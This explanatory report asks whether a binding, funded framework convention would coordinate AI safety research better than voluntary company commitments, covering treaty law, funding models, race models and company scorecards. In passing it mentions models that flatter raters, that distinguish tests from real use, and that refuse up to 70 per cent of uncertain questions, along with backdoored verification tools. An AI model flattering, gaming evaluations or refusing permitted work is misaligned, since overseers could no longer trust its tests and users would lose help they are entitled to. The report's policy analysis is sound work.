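# Binding framework conventions with dedicated funding versus voluntary commitments for AI safety research

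## What does a funded framework convention mean, and what is it compared with?

A funded framework convention for AI safety research would be a binding treaty that sets common aims and institutions, leaves detailed duties to later agreements, and dedicates money to the research. No such treaty exists. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, a few governments and some philanthropists fund and direct most of the research today, under commitments that no court or treaty body enforces. Some scholars have proposed a convention instead, and others have proposed common international funds. Whether a funded treaty would coordinate the research better than the voluntary arrangement depends partly on what these terms mean.

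### Frontier AI and safety research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that develop them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that governments began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A system at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later, which complicates writing rules about frontier AI into a treaty.

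AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. One part of it, alignment research, aims to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For instance, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach it to flatter the raters. Alignment researchers look for training methods that reward correct answers over pleasing ones.

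Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a text involves deception, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Evaluation research measures what a system can do and how it tends to behave. Before a release, testers may check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. They also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so the tests themselves need research.

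Verification research looks for ways to check that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. For example, if a developer declares how it trained a model and has saved copies of the model at intervals, an inspector could rerun a short stretch of the training between two copies to check whether the declared data and method give the declared result. Companies have commercial reasons to fund some alignment work, since customers want models that follow instructions, but verification has few obvious buyers until there is an agreement to verify.

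### How a treaty binds a state, and how it reaches a company

Under international law, whether a document is a treaty depends on its content, and its title matters little. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement under international law, between states or international organisations with treaty-making power, by which the parties intend to create legal rights and duties. A company cannot be a party. Governments often use the word "declaration" when they want to state aspirations without binding themselves, but the United Kingdom and China gave the title "Joint Declaration" to the binding treaty they made on Hong Kong in 1984.

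A government takes on treaty duties in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but binds nobody. Governments then sign it, which for most large treaties expresses support and commits the state not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. The main duties require ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to them, often after a vote in its parliament. Even after ratifying, a state may have to wait for the treaty to enter into force. As the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains, this often happens at a specified time after a fixed number of states have ratified or joined the treaty, and then only for the states that gave their consent.

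A convention may not bind its signatories until long after they sign it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under the published text (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention takes effect a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. In October 2026 it was still not binding on anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

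Under Articles 26 and 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (Trans-Lex text), parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. A legal duty can exist without a court to enforce it. Under the Council of Europe convention, parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any party may leave by sending a notice that takes effect after three months or slightly more. "Binding" therefore means that a state owes a duty under international law, without implying much about the consequences of ignoring it.

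States that never ratify the treaty have no obligations under it. Some treaties pressure such states with a trade measure, a rule that restricts trade in specified goods with states outside the treaty or in breach of it.

Treaties apply to companies through national law. The Council of Europe convention requires each party to adopt or maintain laws or other measures that give effect to the treaty, and to declare how it will deal with private actors. The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces three such declarations. The European Union will apply the convention's principles through its AI Act to companies that sell or use AI systems in the Union. Norway says it will apply the same principles to private actors but names no particular law. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". If one of these governments later did too little, that government, rather than any company, would be in breach of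 the treaty.

The same would hold for a treaty that required frontier AI companies to fund or publish safety research. The requirement would have force only where a government had ratified the treaty and had a law to implement it, and it would matter most in the few places where those companies have their headquarters or largest markets.

### Framework conventions and protocols

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets objectives, general duties and institutions, and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols. Each protocol is itself a treaty and binds only the states that ratify it. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol.

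*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, examines whether a framework convention would suit AI and treats this two-step process as the form's distinguishing feature. It contrasts the process with a piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate a separate treaty on each problem without setting up institutions or procedures for the next one. A framework convention normally states objectives, imposes broad commitments, and creates permanent bodies. The most important is the conference of the parties, a regular meeting at which member states review the treaty and take decisions under it. A secretariat handles the administration.

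The commitments in a framework convention can be very broad. Typical ones require states to take "measures" or "develop policies and strategies" towards the treaty's aims. Villalobos and Maas stress that even these are binding from the day the convention enters into force. The vague wording lets states sign while the hard questions are still open. The risk is that the later protocols are never adopted, or that the states whose participation matters most decline to ratify them. Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, but joining the convention does not oblige a state to join its protocols.

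States can also mix the two forms by writing firm rules where they already agree and leaving the rest for later. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed obligations on transporting waste and left liability to a later protocol. In a treaty on safety research, the placement of the duty to pay would matter a great deal, because a duty in the convention itself would bind every party, while one in a protocol would bind only those that also ratified the protocol.

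### Assessed contributions, pledges and levies

Dedicated funding is money that an agreement sets aside for its purposes, through a fund or budget with its own rules. An assessed contribution is a payment that each member owes under an agreed formula. A pledged contribution is a payment that a donor promises, in an amount it chooses, and may fail to deliver. A levy is a charge at a set rate on a product or activity.

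With assessed contributions, members fix the total budget and divide it, so a state with a 20 per cent share of a $100 million budget owes $20 million. Pledges fix neither the total nor the shares. A levy fixes the rate, and the total changes with the amount being taxed. To take invented figures, a charge of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of spending on AI data centres would raise $100 million, and twice as much if the spending doubled. A levy on companies also needs a law in each country that collects it, so the convention would still have to reach companies through states.

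A single treaty can combine several of these sources. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC) has both assessed and voluntary contributions. Its conference of the parties authorised the secretariat to "request the payment" of assessed contributions according to an agreed scale and to "seek and receive" voluntary ones, wording that reflects their different legal status (WHO FCTC, 2024).

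Assessed and voluntary contributions also pay for different things. The WHO FCTC's *Proposed Workplan and Budget for the financial period 2026–2027* (2025) put the cost of planned activities at $9.2 million, excluding staff. Assessed contributions were to cover $1.3 million of that, nearly all of it for administering the treaty and holding the next conference. Voluntary contributions were to cover the other $7.9 million, including $4.8 million for direct help to countries in carrying out the treaty. A draft decision, the WHO FCTC's *Workplan and Budget for the financial period 2026–2027*, set total assessed contributions at $8.8 million, so most of the money that members owe presumably pays for the secretariat. Although the treaty legally binds its parties, most of the planned help with carrying it out depends on voluntary funding.

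### Two questions that are often merged

Debates about "a treaty or voluntary commitments" tend to conflate whether a promise is binding with whether it is funded. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that creates no legal duty under the instrument in which it is made. It can still have a budget, and a binding treaty may lack one.

| | Money attached | No money attached |
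|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | The Montreal Protocol, with its Multilateral Fund | The Council of Europe's AI convention, once in force |
| **Voluntary** | The AI Safety Fund | The Seoul commitments |

The Montreal Protocol's fund helps developing countries pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. The Council of Europe's AI convention creates no fund for research, although parties that are not Council members must help pay for its conference. In 2023, AI companies and philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, which no treaty obliged them to do, to give grants to independent researchers. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, AI companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks from their systems.

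A voluntary arrangement can become binding. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They find that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements.

The Montreal Protocol and the Seoul commitments are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both legal force and funding. If the protocol did better, the law might explain it, or the money might, or the two might work only together. The chemicals industry also differs from the AI industry, which makes the comparison harder still. Comparisons between neighbouring cells are more informative because only one of the two factors changes, such as between a funded treaty and an unfunded one, or between a voluntary fund and a voluntary promise with no budget.

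The table does not separate binding funding from voluntary funding. The tobacco treaty, for example, belongs in the top row and has money, but much of that money is voluntary. For a treaty in the top left cell, it therefore also matters whether the duty to pay is binding.

### What it would mean to coordinate better

This report compares how well arrangements coordinate safety research on four criteria: more research, less duplication, wider sharing of results, and promises that hold under competitive pressure. An arrangement can meet some of these criteria and not others. A treaty fund might pay for a lot of new research but have no effect on when companies release their models. A voluntary promise to publish might spread results widely without funding any new work.

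"More research" here means research that would not otherwise have happened. If governments put $50 million into a common fund and companies cut their own safety budgets by the same amount, total funding has not grown, though control over the money has shifted.

Duplicated work is wasteful only if nobody learns anything from it. Two companies that separately spend months building the same test have probably wasted one of the efforts. Repeating an experiment to check whether the result holds is not wasteful, and this kind of repetition is valuable where companies assess their own products.

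Sharing matters because a published safety method is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. That invites free-riding, or leaving others to pay. Sharing can also mean giving access only to vetted evaluators, since the details of a test for weapons knowledge may not be safe with anyone else. The extent of sharing depends on who can use the work besides the people who did it.

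Promises kept under competitive pressure are the hardest of the four to observe. A company shows very little by keeping a commitment that requires no sacrifice. Cases are more informative when a rival is about to release a stronger system, or a government fears falling behind another, and keeping the promise would mean delay, expense or disclosing something valuable.

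## Why might AI safety research need an international agreement?

The case for an international agreement starts from a suspicion that every party wants AI safety research done but would prefer that others pay for it. Whether this is true depends on how much each party gains from the research, as a simple hypothetical example can show.

### Five developers and one bill

Suppose each of five AI developers can fund one safety project and publish the results. A project costs its funder 100 and gives each of the five, including the funder, a benefit worth 40. Each project is worth 200 to the group, twice its cost. But a developer that funds a project alone loses 60, so none of them does.

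If all five developers pay, each receives 5 × 40 = 200 for its 100 and gains 100. But a single developer can gain more, 4 × 40 = 160, if it stops paying and keeps reading the other four's papers. Each of the other four then gains only 60.

| Developers paying | Gain of each payer | Gain of each non-payer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | −20 | 80 | 200 |
| 3 | 20 | 120 | 300 |
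| 4 | 60 | 160 | 400 |
| 5 | 100 | none left | 500 |

If the others' payments stay the same, a developer is 60 better off not paying. The smallest group whose members profit is three, with each gaining 20 (3 × 40 − 100). A group of three can also hold together without outside enforcement. If one member leaves, the other two would lose 20 each by continuing, so they stop paying and the one who left gains nothing. With four or five payers, a developer gains by leaving, because those who remain still profit and will presumably continue. The group therefore shrinks to three, and the total gain is 300 instead of the 500 possible if all five paid.

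The economist Scott Barrett argues in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that an agreement between states has to enforce itself, because no world government can make them pay. Its members must be able and willing to punish a defector hard enough to matter. In a large group, members who cut back the public good in retaliation mostly hurt themselves. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, other countries went ahead without it.

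A legal duty to pay therefore changes the incentive to pay only if breaking it costs something. In the example, paying would be the better choice if not paying led to a penalty of more than 60 or the loss of a market worth more than 60.

Suppose instead that the payer gets 120 from its own project, perhaps because the method makes its product sell better, while the others still get 40 each. It profits by 20 even if nobody else pays. The other four still benefit without paying, but this no longer stops the project. Barrett's real-world example is polio vaccines. The United States stood to gain more from them than they cost, a private American foundation paid for the research, and the whole world now uses the results. Tropical diseases do little harm in rich countries, so vaccines against them have lacked such a payer. Where a payer exists, an agreement might still stop five developers from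 each funding the same project, but a shared register of projects could probably do that too.

Some projects need to happen only once but are too expensive for any one party. A shared computing cluster for safety experiments might cost 150 and be worth 40 to each of five developers. If they pay 30 each, each gains 10. A developer that withholds its share loses the cluster if the others cannot cover the gap. States have managed this kind of project fairly well. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that governments established under a 1953 treaty, is one of Barrett's examples.

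### Best effort, weakest participant, total effort

Barrett also distinguishes public goods by how contributions to them combine, a distinction he later built a book around, *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Some goods depend on the single best effort. Once one laboratory knows how to make a vaccine, others can use the knowledge. Other goods depend on the weakest participant. A worldwide attempt to eradicate a disease fails if one country doesn't eliminate it. Still others depend on total effort, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, where a tonne counts the same wherever it is cut.

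Discovering a safety method is a best-effort good. If one group works out how to detect deception inside a model and publishes the technique, nobody else needs to rediscover it. Something similar already happens in capabilities research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues that a company behind the frontier should be able to learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the costly experimentation.

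If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders, every developer must apply the method, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful one. Testing and replication depend more on total effort, because each extra team that probes a model or repeats an experiment adds to what the others have found.

This complicates the case for a research treaty. Money is most effective at producing discoveries, and one rich government or foundation could fund those alone if it cared enough. Applying the discoveries requires everyone to take part, and is only partly a matter of research. A common fund could make application cheaper by offering free tools or helping developers that lack specialist staff, but it could not make anyone accept the tools or the help. Barrett warns that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-participant good, which requires universal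 participation, because states are free not to join.

Voluntary funding can be scarce even when everyone gains, as it was for smallpox eradication. The campaign took about $100 million in outside assistance over roughly ten years, and Barrett puts the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, or 459 times the cost over the long run. The World Health Assembly made about a third of the outside money obligatory. The rest came from bilateral aid and voluntary contributions, which Barrett calls "miserly", and the campaign came close to failing. AI safety research is unlikely to do better with voluntary funding, since nobody can credibly estimate its return.

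Some coordination needs neither money nor enforcement. Pilots and air traffic controllers benefit from using a common language because others use it. A shared format for reporting AI incidents or test results might spread the same way once enough developers and governments had adopted it.

### The race model

Applying a safety method can take time, and a developer that expects a large prize for finishing first may not want the delay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster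 with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut brings in εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

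s = μ / (e × n), or complete safety if μ is at least e × n.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams, building trust between them and agreeing on common aims would reduce the danger.

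Their less intuitive result is that more information can raise the risk. When skill matters more (μ = 2) and two teams are at full enmity, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if both know both. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. At low enmity and low μ, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a good deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

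In the result on information, the harm comes from knowing who is ahead, so the result is not an argument against publishing safety methods. But a treaty with inspections might also reveal who is ahead.

The model does not include research, but it is easy to add. Suppose a new method gives the same protection for half the loss of speed. A team's score becomes c − s/2, which ranks the teams in the same order as 2c − s, so the new method has the same effect as doubling μ. Five hostile teams that chose a safety level of 0.2 before would now choose 0.4. Research therefore helps even without an agreement, but these teams would still face a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

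The model assumes one decisive winner, equal enmity between all teams, and no regulators or customers, so its percentages are not forecasts. It does show how teams can each act sensibly and still produce an outcome none of them wanted. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that raise the same concern about states, that competition between governments could lead them to neglect safety. The paper reports that researchers also prefer international agreements to domestic rules because AI harms cross borders and because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so several countries will probably be needed to check compliance.

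### Reasons to doubt the case

Safety work also makes products reliable, and customers pay for reliability. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the race model on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that development teams would have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. In the example, the payer's own benefit would then be above 100. The argument seems right for failures that a customer would notice, such as a model ignoring instructions, but is less convincing for rare and severe ones. A business that buys a writing assistant will not find out whether the model could help somebody make a weapon, and may not care.

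Some safety research also speeds up progress in capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings described earlier, which makes models both better behaved and more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls such side effects capability externalities. Because of them, a common fund could spend its whole budget on work labelled as safety and still speed up the race. Companies already have commercial reasons to do the work most likely to have this effect, which is an argument for spending common money elsewhere.

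Several independent research groups may also do better than one centrally directed project. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will succeed, and for a best-effort good it is enough that one does. If five independent groups each have a 20 per cent chance, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A single project with their combined budget would need a better than 67 per cent chance to justify the merger. Large joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the international fusion reactor, is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups are on track to overtake it.

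This is a serious objection to a single international laboratory, but a much weaker one to a fund that makes many grants to groups that disagree with each other. The five attempts are also less independent than they look if all five groups work for companies selling similar products. In that case, public money might add variety.

### What rivals could share

A treaty on safety research would be of limited use if the leading AI powers could not safely take part in the research. Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas and ask whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage. They judge cooperation to be easier on verification and protocols, but do not advise against it in the other two areas.

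| Area | What rivals could work on together | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm declared facts, such as the computing power used in a training run | Inspectors learn about hardware and security systems; a partner hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Codes of practice, definitions of an incident, standards for protecting models from theft | States or companies bend the process to their own interests |
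| Infrastructure | Testing software, a shared computing cluster | A partner reuses it to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluation | Tests for false or biased output, the theory of testing | Tests of weapons or hacking skills expose secrets, or methods for drawing out a model's full abilities |

Verification works well because it mostly confirms what one side has already declared. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance roughly what the other would see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden backdoors in verification tools by developing the tools in the open and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

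Evaluation research is harder for rivals to share because a good test of a dangerous ability partly reveals how to achieve it. Testers need techniques that bring out the most a model can do, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own systems. For instance, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test of whether a model could attack a country's power grid might also require detailed knowledge of the grid. Rivals could still share tests of less sensitive behaviour, or study together why test results are unreliable.

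Rival states have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Today much of the contact is between academics. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. These scientists did not need a treaty to work together, but government laboratories and companies with secrets to protect might well want one.

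Bucknall and colleagues assess the dangers of cooperation and leave its benefits for later work, so their ranking is not a list of research priorities. Still, verification is the strongest candidate for joint funding among the kinds of research considered here, because it is comparatively safe for rivals to share and companies have little commercial reason to pay for it.

### Who pays now

Companies probably spend more on safety research than anyone else, but there is no total for them comparable to the figures for donors. This is partly because training on human feedback, for example, may count as safety research in one budget and product development in another. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' research publications and estimates the share of each company's publications that concerns safety. It cautions against comparing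 Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because listing a paper in an index is not the same as putting a post on the company's front page. Publications are also a poor guide to spending, since one paper may take an afternoon and another several months on a large cluster. Companies have pledged money and computing power too, but pledges don't show how much was actually spent.

Philanthropic giving is easier to trace. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors, gives estimates for the main ones:

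| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

With the smaller donors, the estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. They cover AI safety in general, including policy work and training, so the amount for research is lower. Many are guesses from public information. For example, the compiler estimated Longview's 2026 figure by doubling its growth in the first half of the year. Some money may be counted twice, when one donor gives to another. At least one estimate, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, looks too high. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*,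 a separate count of the fund's grants, puts its 2025 total for all causes at about $34 million and AI's share at 86 per cent, or roughly $29 million.

The funding is also concentrated in a few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total and gets most of its own money from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The same few funders tend to support the same organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the rising prominence of AI has brought in little money from newly persuaded donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a new funder, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so part of the expected growth in funding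 depends on the financial success of a developer whose systems the research is meant to make safe.

Giving has nevertheless grown considerably. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, estimated that private American foundations granted just over $300 million to AI programmes of every kind between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. The two counts cover different donors and purposes, so they can be compared only roughly.

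Governments fund AI safety research mainly through national AI safety institutes, which test models, advise ministers and do or commission research. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, and the United States Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. These initial sums cover different periods, and only part of each goes to research.

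The Alignment Project is closer to a common research fund. The British institute launched it in July 2025 with the Canadian institute, companies and philanthropic donors. It started with £15 million to pay for alignment research by outside teams in several countries, and had about £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined. The older AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum chose its latest grantees from over 100 proposals, which suggests that a lack of money limits this work more than a lack of applicants. Both funds mix money from different types of sources, so neither fits in a single category in a table of government, company and philanthropic spending. No partner in either fund owes an assessed contribution.

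Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investments. Even the hoped-for $1.8 billion in philanthropic giving is less than 1 per cent of $200 billion. A modest charge on AI investment, like those in some proposals for common funds, could therefore raise more than all donors now give. This ratio is not a measure of how much safety research would be enough, because buildings and chips cost far more than researchers do, and some of those chips will run safety experiments.

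### Coordination without obligation

Governments and researchers already coordinate some of this work without a treaty. In November 2024, national institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Bucknall and colleagues describe a pilot in which members used one software package from the British institute and another from Singapore. This cooperation saves some duplication and makes results easier to compare across countries, but the network cannot require developers to submit models or members to fund research.

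The *International AI Safety Report* coordinates knowledge. More than 100 experts guided the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The British institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments with opposed policies support the same document. Participation can still lapse. The United States and China both took part in the interim edition of 2024, but Bengio and colleagues name China, and not the United States, among the nominating countries for 2026.

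More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore in April 2025 and published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities the following month. It groups research problems under three headings: assessing the risks of a system, developing systems that are trustworthy from the start, and keeping control of them after release. It also identifies topics on which competitors share an interest in cooperating. A funder could use it to spot gaps or avoid paying for the same work twice. But it assigns no topics and comes with no budget, so a company can endorse every priority and leave the expensive ones to its rivals.

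## What have voluntary commitments by AI companies delivered?

AI companies have kept many of their voluntary safety commitments, particularly promises to test models and publish documents about risk. They have done less well on promises that cost a lot or would reveal something valuable. Few of the promises concern research. The largest of these was OpenAI's pledge to give research a fifth of its computing power, which it apparently did not fulfil.

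### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple became the 16th company to sign in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second set of voluntary commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Some companies agreed to both sets, but the Seoul group also included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

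| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Advance AI safety research; study risks to society; build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Give priority to research on risks to society |
| **Testing and security** | Red-team models; protect model weights; reward outsiders who find flaws | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life; set thresholds for intolerable risk |
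| **Disclosure** | Report abilities, limits and safety tests; share information with companies and governments; label AI-made audio and images | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| **Stopping** | No promise | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

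Both sets of commitments describe research in general terms. In the White House text, companies "commit generally to" advancing safety research, in a sentence that also covers protecting privacy and children. It sets no amount, topic or deadline, so a company could probably meet the commitment with research it already planned to do.

The promises about testing and disclosure are more specific, but at first they covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a model that matched the leading ones was exempt. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments also called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as the journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out when the first seven signed.

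### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The most thorough check of the White House commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then checked each of the 16 companies against these indicators, using evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest.

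The companies met 53 per cent of the indicators on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that runs the AI Safety Fund, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on commitments that suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. All 16 had joined an information-sharing forum, but only seven belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

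Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where 11 showed no evidence of meeting any indicator. Wang and colleagues give the average score as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the company scores they report. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ a good deal from what they do. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero, though it might have a good reason for secrecy, since details of its defences could help a thief. The method can also inflate scores. Eight companies that make no audio or image models received full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-made audio and images, which are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score.

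Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Some were already red-teaming their models before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group did better because its business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. If so, part of the difference comes from which companies chose to sign early rather than from the effect of signing.

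Competing AI companies have sometimes shared more than they promised. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, with some safety filters relaxed, and jointly published the results. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that several OpenAI models were more willing than Anthropic's to help with misuse, while two Anthropic models refused up to 70 per cent of questions they were unsure about. Each company thus published unflattering findings about itself. Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access over a dispute about terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests. This kind of sharing did not require a treaty, but either company could end it at any time.

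### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments have mainly produced published safety frameworks. In a typical framework, a company lists the model abilities that worry it, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them. It also specifies which safeguards it will apply if a model reaches a given level of ability.

The *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that have published a frontier safety framework, or about 60 per cent of the 20 signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 12 include the leading American developers, so the share is higher if companies are weighted by how capable their models are. Smaller developers and Chinese developers are less likely to have published one.

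AI companies have published safety frameworks, but the content is weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52 per cent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not state the capability level at which the company would pause development.

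That second omission matters because the Seoul commitments included a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. If a company publishes its framework as promised but never states a clear threshold, nobody can show that it has crossed one, so this more demanding promise is almost impossible to test.

Stelling and colleagues apply a demanding standard, and a company can work carefully but publish a thin document. The frameworks have also given legislators working examples to copy. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar. Providing these examples may be the Seoul promise's most important achievement, though the resulting rules mean that some of the newer frameworks are no longer purely voluntary.

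### Pledges of money and computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made the most specific research promise of the period. It set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a substantial offer because safety researchers need computing power for experiments on large models.

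OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that same month. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has published no accounts showing how much computing power the team received.

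The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company has grown a great deal since. If its computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would fall to 2 per cent of the total. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that the deadline has not passed, but the team that was to use the computing power no longer exists.

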